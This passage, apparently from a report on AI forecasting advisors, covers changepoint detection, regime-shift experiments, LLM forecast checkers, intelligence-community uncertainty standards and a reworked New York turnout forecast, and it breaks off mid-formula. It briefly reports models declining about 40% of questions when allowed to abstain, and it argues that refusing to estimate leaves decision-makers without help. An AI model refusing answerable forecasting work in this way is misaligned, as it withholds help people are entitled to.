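Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected many such cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and launched a national vaccination campaign. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign after reports of a rare paralysing illness among recipients. Neustadt and May recommended listing what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, then how the present resembles the past case and how it differs, which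 an AI advisor could do in seconds.

These cases suggest a lower human baseline than the students' 80% precision does. The students had no stake in the answer and rarely claimed an analogy, while the officials had to act and already had vivid memories of earlier crises. But historians choose famous failures, so the cases don't show how often leaders misuse history.

Compared with that baseline, an AI advisor could make decisions better or worse. It might have made President Johnson's officials less attached to the Korean analogy by giving them several rival precedents and explaining how each differed from Vietnam. But if they had asked how the Korean experience applied to Vietnam, it might have given them a more detailed version of the argument they already believed.

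None of the studies discussed here directly measures whether AI advisors make leaders rely more on outdated precedent. The bail study used real decisions, but it compared judges with an algorithm whose predictions still worked in that setting. The private-information experiment tested the relevant mechanism, but with online participants and ordinary products. A direct field test would compare similar organizations with and without an advisor, before and after a change in the process that generates the data, and record what staff believed before they saw the advice.

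## Detecting that the past record no longer applies

Much of the damage from an outdated record happens before anyone notices that conditions have changed. *Changepoint detection* is a branch of statistics meant to detect such changes sooner. Its classic use is detecting when the quality of a factory's output has dropped, but the same methods can monitor an advisor's forecasts or the data behind them.

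### False alarms and delay

Suppose a supplier delivers once a week, and 5% of its deliveries are late. If something goes badly wrong at the supplier, half will be late. The customer wants to find out quickly when that happens, but an occasional late delivery is normal. The table shows how three simple alarm rules would perform.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Average wait for a false alarm if nothing has changed | Average wait for an alarm after a break |
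|---|---|---|
| One late delivery | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Two late deliveries in a row | 420 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Three late deliveries in a row | 8,420 weeks | 14 weeks |

The most sensitive rule raises a false alarm about every five months, and staff would soon ignore it. Waiting for three late deliveries in a row almost eliminates false alarms, but the company then takes more than three months, on average, to notice a real problem. Better rules exist, but none can remove the trade-off, because bad luck and a real problem can produce the same run of late deliveries.

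Instead of using a fixed rule, a forecaster can keep a running estimate of the probability that a break has happened. This requires a *hazard rate*, the chance of a break in each period. Suppose it is 2% a week. A late delivery is ten times as likely after a break as before one, so after each late delivery the estimate becomes

10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*)

where *b* is the probability, just before the delivery, that a break has happened. For the first late delivery, *b* is 2% and the estimate rises to 17%. Another week brings another 2% chance of a break, so *b* is about 19% before the next delivery. If that one is late too, the estimate jumps to 70%, and a third late delivery takes it to 96%. If the second delivery is on time, the estimate falls to 11% instead.

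The hazard rate matters a lot at first. If it were 0.2% a week, the estimates after one, two and three late deliveries would be 2%, 18% and 69%, so the forecaster would need about one more late delivery to reach the same conclusion. The hazard rate is itself a base rate, and it is hard to measure. A company may have seen only one or two breaks at its own suppliers, and if it counts breaks at other companies' suppliers, it has to decide which are comparable.

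### Bayesian changepoint detection, step by step

The calculation above assumes that the forecaster knows how often deliveries will be late after a break, but in practice nobody knows this. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for learning it from the data as they arrive.

The method tracks the *run length*, which is the number of observations since the last break. It gives a probability to every possible run length and updates them all after each observation:

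1. For each run length, it uses only the data from that run to calculate how likely the new observation was.
2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that likelihood, so run lengths that predicted the observation well gain weight.
3. It divides each result in two. A share equal to the hazard rate goes to a run length of zero, meaning that a new run is about to begin, and the rest goes to a run that is one observation longer.
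4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and forecasts the next observation by averaging the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the supplier has made 50 deliveries since the last break, 2 of them late, and the hazard rate is again 2%. Under Laplace's rule, described earlier, the old run gives the next delivery a 5.8% chance of being late, while a new run with no data gives it a 50% chance. The next three deliveries are all late.

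| Late deliveries in a row | Chance that a break has happened | Forecast that the next delivery will be late | Laplace's rule applied to the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 93% | 74% | 10.9% |

After three late deliveries, a forecaster who keeps counting the whole record still expects the next one to be on time. By then, the changepoint method has largely discarded the 50 old deliveries, and nobody had to choose an estimation window. The method assumes that conditions before a break don't help predict conditions after it. This assumption is too strong for small shifts, where old data can still improve a forecast.

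Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the Watergate affair and an oil embargo. They set the hazard rate at 1 in 250 trading days, or about one break a year. For British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962, they used 1 in 1,000 weeks. Both applications were demonstrations, and Adams and MacKay did not count missed breaks or false alarms. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher hazard rate makes the method more sensitive. Choosing the rate therefore also means choosing a balance between false alarms and delay.

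### How well people detect a shift

Organizations have mostly relied on their staff to notice when the past record no longer applies. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people do this in three experiments with students at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. Each bin's main color made up 60% of its balls in the noisiest version and 90% in the clearest. Participants knew all these numbers.

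The right answer depends heavily on them. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, give the example of two blue balls at the start. If the bins are noisy and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that the bin has changed is only 17%. If the bins are clear and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is 96%. (Their paper gives 92%, which is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch.)

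Massey and Wu predicted *system neglect*, meaning that people would react mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produced them. People would then tend to overreact where switches are rare and the evidence is noisy, and to underreact where switches are common and the evidence is clear. This prediction is about how reactions differ between settings and does not imply that people overreact on average. In the first experiment, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings.

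In that experiment, 40 participants estimated the chance of a switch after every ball. When a blue ball appeared in the clearest and least stable setting, the correct estimate typically rose by 23 percentage points and participants raised theirs by 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, the rises were 6 and 2 points. The shortfall was therefore larger in the clear, unstable setting in points, but not as a share of the correct rise. This means the experiment supports the hypothesis less clearly than it first appears to, although a model fitted to all the answers did show the predicted pattern.

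The other two experiments are more convincing. In the second, Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls so that the correct final probability was about the same in every setting. The 32 participants still gave answers too high in the stable, noisy settings and too low in the unstable, clear ones, and 29 of them showed this tendency individually.

In the third, 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for an ideal forecaster. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first predicted blue when the chance that the bin had changed was only 11% on average. In the least stable and clearest setting, they waited until it was 90%. An ideal forecaster switches as soon as the chance passes 50%. Part of the wait was unavoidable, because a single blue ball in the clearest setting can raise the correct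 probability from 20% to 75%, so even an ideal forecaster would rarely switch near 50%.

Practice only modestly weakened system neglect when Li and colleagues had 240 participants repeat the task 20 times in one unchanging setting, with feedback after each round. Average earnings did not improve overall. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found a similar pattern when people forecast demand from a series of numbers. People overreacted in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones, and the overreaction reduced their accuracy more.

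These results suggest that companies in calm industries should be more skeptical of their staff's alarms than companies in turbulent ones, where the greater danger is that staff wait too long. But real managers don't know the hazard rate or the quality of their evidence, and the experiments don't show how managers would act without those numbers.

### Language models as break detectors

AI advisors may also be prone to system neglect, because language models often reproduce human biases. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave models the instructions from nine published experiments, including the one on demand forecasting. Across the nine, the models largely reproduced the effects found in people, although the spread of their answers often differed from that of people's answers. But the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none was a reasoning model,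 so current advisors may do better.

Models do well when the evidence of a change is clear. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested except DeepSeek significantly outperformed people. The task is famous, though, so the models had probably learned from their training data that the rule would change. Results on another task were mixed. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), both people and models sometimes revised all their answers after a single error and sometimes relearned them gradually.

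In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, 1,000 random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then jumped to 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens (150 numbers and their commas) to return to normal. Wider predictions are a sensible response to a sudden change, and Adams and MacKay's method also produces them. When the series switched back and forth several times, the model adjusted faster to later switches than to earlier ones.

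The model also adapted much faster than the "ideal observer" that Sarfati and colleagues used for comparison. But that observer assumes that the process never changes, so after 100 new numbers its estimate of the mean would have risen only from 300 to about 336. A changepoint method would have been a harder test. The jump was also very easy to detect, since a reading of 700 is about 3,000 times as likely after the jump as before.

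The experiment shows that a language model can abandon an old pattern when new numbers no longer fit it. But the agent in the sanctions case had a different problem, because its evidence of a change was a fact about a deadline, and no numbers had changed yet.

### Reading documents as well as data

Language models could help most when people announce a change in writing before it appears in the data. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to find changes in American monetary policy between 2010 and 2024. The system uses the minutes of 120 Federal Reserve meetings and daily data on 14 variables, including government bond yields, inflation and unemployment.

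Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each set of minutes with the previous one and decides whether policy has made a major turn. For each date Claude proposes, a statistical test then checks whether two separate models, one for the 90 days before and one for the 90 days after, fit the data much better than a single model. The system also works in reverse, with a conventional detector proposing dates from the data and Claude accepting those that the minutes could plausibly explain.

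The researchers compared the results with a list of 26 policy changes. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real changes found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Changes found (of 26) | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector using data alone | 17 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Claude's proposals, checked against the data | 20 | 3 | 0.82 |
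| Best combination of both directions | 23 | 7 | 0.82 |

The combination finds three more changes than Claude's checked proposals but raises four more false alarms. The F1 score weights missed changes and false alarms equally, but an organization that loses much more from a missed change than from a false alarm should prefer the combination. Yi and colleagues argue that all seven of the combination's false alarms were early signs of a change or smaller steps within an existing policy. But they made that judgment after seeing the alarms, and one could explain away many false alarms in the same way.

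The statistical check contributed less than the design suggests, because it rejected none of the dates Claude proposed. The good score therefore reflects Claude's reading of the minutes and perhaps its memory, since it had probably learned about these well-known policy changes in training. The paper's discussion of limitations does not mention this possibility. The list of 26 changes also favours methods that read text, since most of the changes were official announcements.

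The scoring was also generous, because an alarm counted as correct if it fell within 90 days of a listed change, and about 60% of the days in the period are that close to one. Most of Claude's dates matched exactly, so luck can't explain its score, but the detectors that used only data may have done little better than chance. A test that needs 90 days of data from after a break can confirm the break's date later but can't give a warning on the day.

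Claude's instructions also favor precedent. They tell it to expect no more than one major turn a year and to choose "incremental" when in doubt. This works like a low hazard rate and probably helps explain why there were only three false alarms. In a year with several real turns, the same instructions could make Claude miss some.

In *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026), ten statistical methods each estimate when a series changed, and the system accepts a date if enough of them agree, for example five. The system uses the language model only after this step, to suggest historical events that could explain the change or to search an organization's own documents for a cause.

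An explanation can help staff decide whether a change is likely to last, but it is weak evidence that a change happened. Something newsworthy happens almost every month, so a model asked to explain a false alarm can usually find a plausible cause. An organization could check this by mixing some randomly chosen dates in with the flagged ones. If the model explains the random dates just as confidently, its explanations don't help separate real breaks from noise.

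### A checker that favours precedent

Some organizations use a second model to check the forecasts of the first. Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Forecast Critic*, tested this at Amazon, where automated systems forecast demand for millions of products. A language model looks at a chart of past values and a forecast, then judges whether the forecast is reasonable. On 500 charts, half with deliberate errors, the best model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert. On real sales data, the forecasts that models flagged had errors at least 10% larger than the others.

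The checker is useful for catching malfunctions, such as a forecast that suddenly drops to the wrong level. But under its instructions, a reasonable forecast "should generally follow the same direction" as the historical data. If a shop is about to lose half its customers because a bridge is closing, an accurate forecast will show a sharp fall. A checker with these instructions would probably flag that forecast as an error and pass one that continued the old sales.

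The test could not reveal this problem because every correct forecast in it continued the formula that had generated the history, so assuming that the future would resemble the past never reduced the checker's accuracy. An organization that adds such a checker to an advisor may think it has a second opinion, when both have the same preference for precedent.

Giving the checker more information helps somewhat. In another test, Bhan and colleagues told the models when sales promotions would run, and the charts showed whether past promotions had raised sales. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.84. All the models did worst when the forecast left out a rise it should have included, which is the mistake a forecaster makes by ignoring a known change. This test still relied on precedent, because the models had to judge the next promotion by the previous ones.

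### Unusual inputs and wider ranges

Two other techniques come with narrow mathematical or statistical guarantees. *Out-of-distribution detection* compares a new case with the data a model learned from and flags it if the difference is too large. Engineers often set the threshold to flag a fixed share of ordinary cases, such as 5%, which controls the rate of false alarms as long as ordinary cases stay the same. This threshold does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of novel cases, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a case might be new.

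The technique also misses some breaks because it checks whether the inputs have changed, not whether the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. Suppose a new law makes it easier for borrowers to abandon their debts. Next month's loan applications may look just like last month's, so the detector raises no alarm, even though the default rate doubles. Conversely, an application from a town where the bank has never lent may trigger an alarm even though borrowers there repay as reliably as anyone else.

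*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put a range around a forecast. Suppose an advisor has forecast a company's sales for 99 months. A range that extends above and below the next forecast by the size of the advisor's 90th-smallest error has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual figure, however crude the advisor's method. This guarantee no longer holds after a structural break, because it requires the new month to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 months is equally likely.

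In 2021 the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version that changes the range after each forecast. It starts with a target miss rate, such as 10%, and then adjusts the rate it uses to set the next range:

new rate = old rate + *γ* × (10% − miss)

Here "miss" is 100% if the last range did not contain the outcome and 0% if it did, and *γ* controls how fast the rate adjusts. If *γ* is 0.05, each miss lowers the rate by 4.5 points, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.5 points, which narrows the range. After three misses in a row, the rate falls below zero and the range covers every possible value, so it cannot miss but is useless for planning.

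Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, even if the data keep changing. With these settings, their proof guarantees that the miss rate is within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 forecasts, and within 1.9 points after 1,000. A company that makes monthly forecasts would need 83 years to make 1,000. The proof also doesn't rule out a cluster of misses just after a break, when the company most needs a reliable range.

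### Before any new data exist

All these methods, except systems that read documents, need observations from after the break, or at least an unusual case to examine. An organization may have to decide before it has either. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example has just been taken over, and the customer must decide this week whether to sign a five-year contract. The record contains 50 deliveries under the old owner and none under the new one. A three-month trial contract would provide about 13 more deliveries, but the supplier may refuse one.

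Even when some time has passed, the data may be too sparse to reveal a break. In the sanctions case, if amendments had continued at their old rate, there was still about a 32% chance of none during the question's eleven weeks. Seeing none would therefore have been only about three times as likely if amendments had stopped as if they had continued, which is weak evidence of a break. The question would have been settled before a detector had enough data to justify an alarm.

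The useful evidence was that the deadline behind the amendments was about to pass, and it was available at the start. Without waiting for new data, a forecaster could ask what had caused each amendment and whether that cause still operated. In the supplier case, the equivalent is to find out why deliveries had been punctual. The old record is probably still a good guide if the reason was an experienced warehouse manager who has stayed, but probably not if the old owner paid for spare lorries and the new one has sold them.

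The answer can also go into the changepoint calculation as a higher hazard rate for that week. If the customer puts the chance of a break after the takeover at 30% instead of 2%, the forecast probability of a late delivery rises from about 6% to 18.5% before any delivery arrives. The first late delivery then raises the probability of a break to 81%, compared with 17% in the original example.

This test also has weaknesses. Official records may give the wrong cause for a pattern, and people who want to ignore a base rate can always invent a cause and claim it has disappeared. The 30% is also a judgment, unless the customer can find out how often deliveries got worse after similar takeovers, but the customer can check whether the lorries are still there.

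## How an advisor can report that precedent may not apply

An advisor that doubts its base rate has to express the doubt in a form that helps someone decide. In the sanctions case, the agent's notes mentioned that the September package might reduce the need for further action, but its forecast was still 95%. A manager who read only the forecast would have missed the doubt, and could not have judged from the notes how much it mattered.

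### Six signals

The customer in the supplier example has a record of 50 deliveries, a new owner to deal with and a five-year contract to sign. The table lists six signals that could accompany or replace a forecast that 6% of deliveries will be late. In a *pre-mortem*, forecasters imagine that their forecast has failed and ask what most likely went wrong.

| Signal | Example | Use to the customer |
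|---|---|---|
| Range across reference classes | 6% from this supplier's record, 15% from other suppliers after a takeover | Shows whether the choice of past cases affects the decision |
| Confidence, separate from probability | Low, because the record contains no deliveries under the new owner | Shows whether more information could change the estimate |
| Cause of the base rate | The old owner paid for spare lorries | Gives staff a fact to check |
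| Pre-mortem | If delays become common, the new owner has probably sold the lorries | Suggests a precaution, such as a penalty clause |
| Indicators | Two late deliveries in the first month would raise the estimate sharply | Settles in advance when to reconsider |
| Refusal to give a number | No reliable estimate is possible | Warns of a problem without helping to solve it |

How much a range matters depends on the decision. If the customer would sign at any rate below 20%, then 6% and 15% lead to the same choice. If a third plausible class gave 40%, the customer would need to find out which class fits best. The true rate may also fall outside the range, because all the classes may come from conditions that have ended.

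Asking about causes can also expose a badly chosen reference class. *Pre-Mortem and Sanity Check*, a blog post on building forecasting bots, describes a hypothetical bot that gives a 3% chance of snow in New York on the Fourth of July. That figure reflects a real base rate, since the city has snow on about 12 days a year, or 3.3% of all days. But snow requires cold weather, so a forecaster who remembers that will count only days in July.

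### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

American intelligence agencies report uncertainty under a written standard, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It separates *likelihood*, the chance that something will happen, from *confidence*, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining the two confused senior readers. For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is improbable or that the evidence is thin.

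Two forecasts can give the same probability but deserve very different confidence. Suppose one supplier has been late with 19 of 98 deliveries, and another has made three deliveries, all on time. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being late next time. If both are then late, the estimate for the first rises to 21% and the estimate for the second to 33%.

The difference matters when the customer can wait, pay for more information or choose a shorter contract. A customer who must accept or refuse a single delivery today and cares only about average cost should treat the two suppliers alike. An advisor that reports low confidence should therefore also suggest what would raise it.

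Confidence levels can mislead in a novel situation if they depend mainly on the quality of the sources. According to National Intelligence University, sourcing carried the most weight in all the criteria it reviewed, although some also included assumptions and the difficulty of the question. Perfect records of the supplier's 50 deliveries could still be weak evidence about the new owner. ODNI partly addresses this by requiring analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Here the assumption is that the new owner will run the business as the old one did.

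The directive also assigns probabilities to phrases. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, which is too broad for an organization that acts on risks above 30%. Dhami (2018) notes that people often understand the same phrase differently, and that Canadian analysts avoided numbers partly because others could use them to test the analysts' performance. An organization that wants to learn from its advisor's mistakes should ask for the number as well as the phrase, so that it can test the advisor's performance.

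Asking a language model for its confidence is a poor substitute for asking for its reasons. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent wordings of the request could change a model's confidence score enough to reverse a decision based on a threshold. Repeating the request doesn't help, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The paper recommends outside checks when confidence is low.

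An advisor may be right to refuse to estimate a probability when the question is too vague to have an answer. Otherwise, refusing leaves the manager to choose a probability without help, since signing or not signing the contract implies some view of the risk. A wide range with an explanation is usually more useful than no estimate. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

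### The New York turnout forecast, rewritten

The forecast for New York's 2025 mayoral election shows what these signals could add. The Opus agent gave a 25% chance of at least 1.3 million ballots because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. But all four elections from 1989 to 2001 passed 1.3 million. Another plausible reference class is general elections in which the sitting mayor was not running, which fits 2025 because Eric Adams had withdrawn in September.

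| Past elections | Reached 1.3 million | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2021 | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| 1989–2021 | 4 of 9 | 45% |
| 1989–2021, sitting mayor not running | 2 of 4 | 50% |

FutureSearch attributes the low turnout in recent elections to uncompetitive races and to party primaries that excluded about 1.4 million voters. According to City & State (2026), voters had to join a party by 14 February, four months before the primary. But the excluded voters could already vote in every earlier general election, so their exclusion from primaries can't by itself explain a change in 2025. The new factor was Andrew Cuomo, a prominent independent candidate who had a reason to court them.

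The threshold was also closer than "not since 2001" suggests. The NYC Campaign Finance Board's *Voter Analysis Report* gives 5.3 million registered voters in 2025 and a turnout of 23.3% in the 2021 general election. The same turnout in 2025 would have produced about 1.23 million votes, so reaching 1.3 million required only about 5% more votes.

There were signs of such an increase. CBS News estimated that 1.1 million people voted in June's primary, and the NYC Campaign Finance Board puts primary turnout at 29.9%, up from 26.5% in 2021. If general election turnout had risen by the same proportion, about 1.39 million people would have voted. NYC Votes (2025) reported that daily registrations before the primary peaked at nearly 17,000, compared with 3,000 in 2021.

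There were also reasons for caution. The Democratic primary drew over a third more voters in 2021 than in 2013, but the general election drew only about 6% more. If primary turnout had been as weakly linked to general election turnout in 2025, fewer than 1.3 million people would have voted in the general election. Polls in October also showed the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, leading by more than ten points, and some people don't bother to vote when the result seems settled.

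An advisor has to turn this mixed evidence into a number. Suppose it judges that the evidence is twice as likely in a year that reaches 1.3 million as in one that does not. Doubling the odds turns the three estimates in the table into 25%, 62% and 67%. The first is exactly the agent's forecast, so the gap between 25% and the higher figures can come entirely from the choice of past elections. A simple average of the three is about 50%. The advice in mid-October could then have read:

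> There is about a 50% chance that at least 1.3 million people will vote, though estimates range from 25% to 67% depending on which past elections are used. Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests on nine elections, and low turnout since 2005 may reflect one-sided races that are a poor guide to this one. If turnout falls short, it will most likely be because the enthusiasm in June did not spread beyond primary voters. If it goes far above 1.3 million, it will most likely be because voters outside the main parties turned out in unusually large numbers. Early voting starts on 25 October. About 170,000 people voted early in the 2021 general election. An early vote total below 300,000 this time should lower the estimate, and a total above 500,000 should raise it.

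The early-voting thresholds are based on the primary. Gothamist's *Nearly a quarter of NYC's early voters were new Democratic primary participants* (2025) reported 385,184 early votes, about twice as many as in 2021. Overall primary turnout rose much less, so many of those people had probably switched from voting on election day. A similar doubling in the general election, to about 340,000 early votes, would therefore have been weak evidence of a high total.

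An organization that prepares for risks above 30% would have ignored the agent's forecast of 25% but acted on the rewritten forecast of 50%. However, anyone who rewrites a failed forecast already knows what happened, and that knowledge can influence almost every step of the rewrite.

| Part of the advice | Known in mid-October? | How hindsight could creep in |
|---|---|---|
| Older elections as a reference class | Yes | They seem more relevant to someone who knows that turnout was high |
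| 5.3 million registered voters | Approximately | The final figure appeared after the election |
| Higher primary turnout | Yes | It is easy to forget that the rise in 2021 had little effect on the general election |
| Evidence twice as likely in a high-turnout year | No, this is a judgment | Someone who knows the result may choose a larger ratio |
| Early voting as an indicator | Yes, but not the 2025 total | It seems an obvious choice to someone who knows the total |

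amNewYork gives that early-voting total as 732,866, which would have raised the estimate well before the polls closed. Other striking facts, such as record turnout among young voters, became known only after the election and cannot be held against the agent.

Even the rewritten advice gave little indication that the total could reach 2.2 million votes. Its arithmetic implied 1.2 to 1.4 million, and only the pre-mortem raised the possibility of a much larger number. Election officials deciding how many ballots to print would have needed a forecast of the total. The outcome also doesn't prove that 50% was a better forecast than 25%, since an event with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. A fair test would apply the same procedure to many questions, including some where the old pattern held.

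### Evidence that the methods improve forecasts

The best evidence for using these methods together is a randomized trial, cited by Liptay and colleagues, in which training improved human forecasters' accuracy by 6–12%. The training covered ten principles, including comparison classes and pre-mortems, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them helped.

The BTF-2 ranking of considerations described earlier offers suggestive evidence about AI systems. Pre-mortem or post-mortem analysis ranked in the top three in 37.8% of forecasts by FutureSearch's system, 9.5% of those by the Opus agent, and a smaller share of those by the agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Attention to other perspectives ranked in the top three in 20.3% of forecasts by FutureSearch's system and 5.1% of those by the Opus agent.

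This is a correlation, and there are other explanations for the better score. FutureSearch's system also combined several runs and used forecasts of related questions. Averaging the four ordinary agents lowered the Brier score from the Opus agent's 0.130 to 0.125, almost halfway to the system's 0.119. The system's fixed format, which FutureSearch says includes the strongest arguments on each side and the main uncertainties, may also have inflated the difference. A required paragraph about what could go wrong may have had no effect on the number.

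Experiments on prompts come closer to testing cause and effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 questions, first with a plain request for a probability and then with 37 variations on it. The table shows how some of the variations changed the Brier score in the main analysis. A negative change is an improvement.

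| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Pre-mortem | −0.008 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Permission to abstain | 0.000 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only two of the 37 prompt variations, Bayesian reasoning and a prompt called Propose-Evaluate-Select (+0.033), had statistically significant effects in this analysis, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler test also found significant gains from the first two prompts, which slightly supports using base rates. Forecasts under the Bayesian prompt were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the plain prompt. This may explain the harm, since more extreme forecasts are penalized more when they are wrong. Updating on evidence is still correct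 in principle, but a model that makes up its starting probability and likelihood ratios can apply the method correctly and still reach a confident wrong answer.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested combinations of prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably improved forecasts. One that paired a pre-mortem with a comparison of scenarios scored slightly worse than the plain prompt, and a procedure written by superforecasters, in which the model estimated odds under several conditions, made forecasts significantly worse.

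When models were allowed to abstain, they declined to answer about 40% of the time. On the questions they did answer, their forecasts were no more accurate than the ones they made under the plain prompt. An organization would want to know whether the models declined the questions they would have got most wrong, but this comparison doesn't show that.

These experiments don't rule out a benefit in novel situations. The models are now old, and they had to answer without searching. A prompt to check whether the cause of a base rate still holds is unlikely to work if the model can't search for the cause. Small average effects could also hide larger ones on the few questions where a pattern broke. But the experiments undermine the idea that adding the words "consider several reference classes" to a prompt will fix the problem.

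The evidence is better for looking at new facts as they arrive. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several dates. Access to dated news improved the forecasts of all 12, and the gains were largest when the models recorded more new evidence. Letting the models carry a notebook of their beliefs, evidence and open questions from one date to the next improved the forecasts of only six. Writing down indicators may therefore help less than making sure a person or system checks them.

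### How people respond to stated doubt

A well-founded warning can still fail if readers ignore it or respond to the wrong part. In an early large experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects.

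Small changes in an advisor's wording can greatly affect whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". They relied on it 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure" and 68% with "I'm fairly sure". The gap between those two could be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Even so, an advisor that chooses such phrases casually may change a decision without meaning to.

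People can also respond to features unrelated to accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between its actual and perceived accuracy.

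*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence in their decisions depended more on the AI system's stated certainty than on whether its advice was correct. Both effects were small. On a seven-point scale, high certainty raised average confidence by about 0.25 points and correct advice by about 0.14. Explaining the uncertainty did not change people's confidence.

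Showing uncertainty in more detail does not always help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people an AI system's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw uncertain words highlighted. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI system more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as if they no longer needed to check the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

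When an advisor lists causes, assumptions and indicators, the list may look so careful that staff think no further checking is necessary. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a similar effect with citations, which can raise trust even when they give weak support. A warning should therefore come with a task, such as phoning a supplier to ask about lorries.

When an advisor warns that precedent may not apply, the person it warns has to be able to judge the case themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept the AI system's confident recommendations more often than its doubtful ones, but their decisions did not improve. They had trouble with the same cases as the AI system, so they had no better judgment of their own to rely on when they distrusted it. Staff who know something the advisor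 doesn't may do better. If they have no such knowledge, the warning should go to someone who has it.

The evidence suggests that an advisor will lose less trust by expressing doubt as a range, such as "25–67%", than by saying "turnout is hard to predict". Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments on uncertainty and trust, published in 2020, including one in a news story on the BBC's website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust more. The experiments used estimates of present facts, such as unemployment, rather than forecasts. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using a tool that estimated their earnings, found no significant difference in trust between designs that showed ranges and those that did not.

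Repeated false alarms are a greater danger to trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. Because the study was observational, other differences between these places may explain part of the effect.

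In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Frequent false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, but moderately reducing false alarms had little effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. A probability lets people see why a warning may be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen, and lets them save expensive precautions for larger risks.

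### Scoring the warnings

AI companies already warn users that their chatbots can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway. Ignoring the warning is partly reasonable, because it appears on every answer and so can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

The general rule is that a warning multiplies the odds that a case is novel by

hit rate / false-alarm rate

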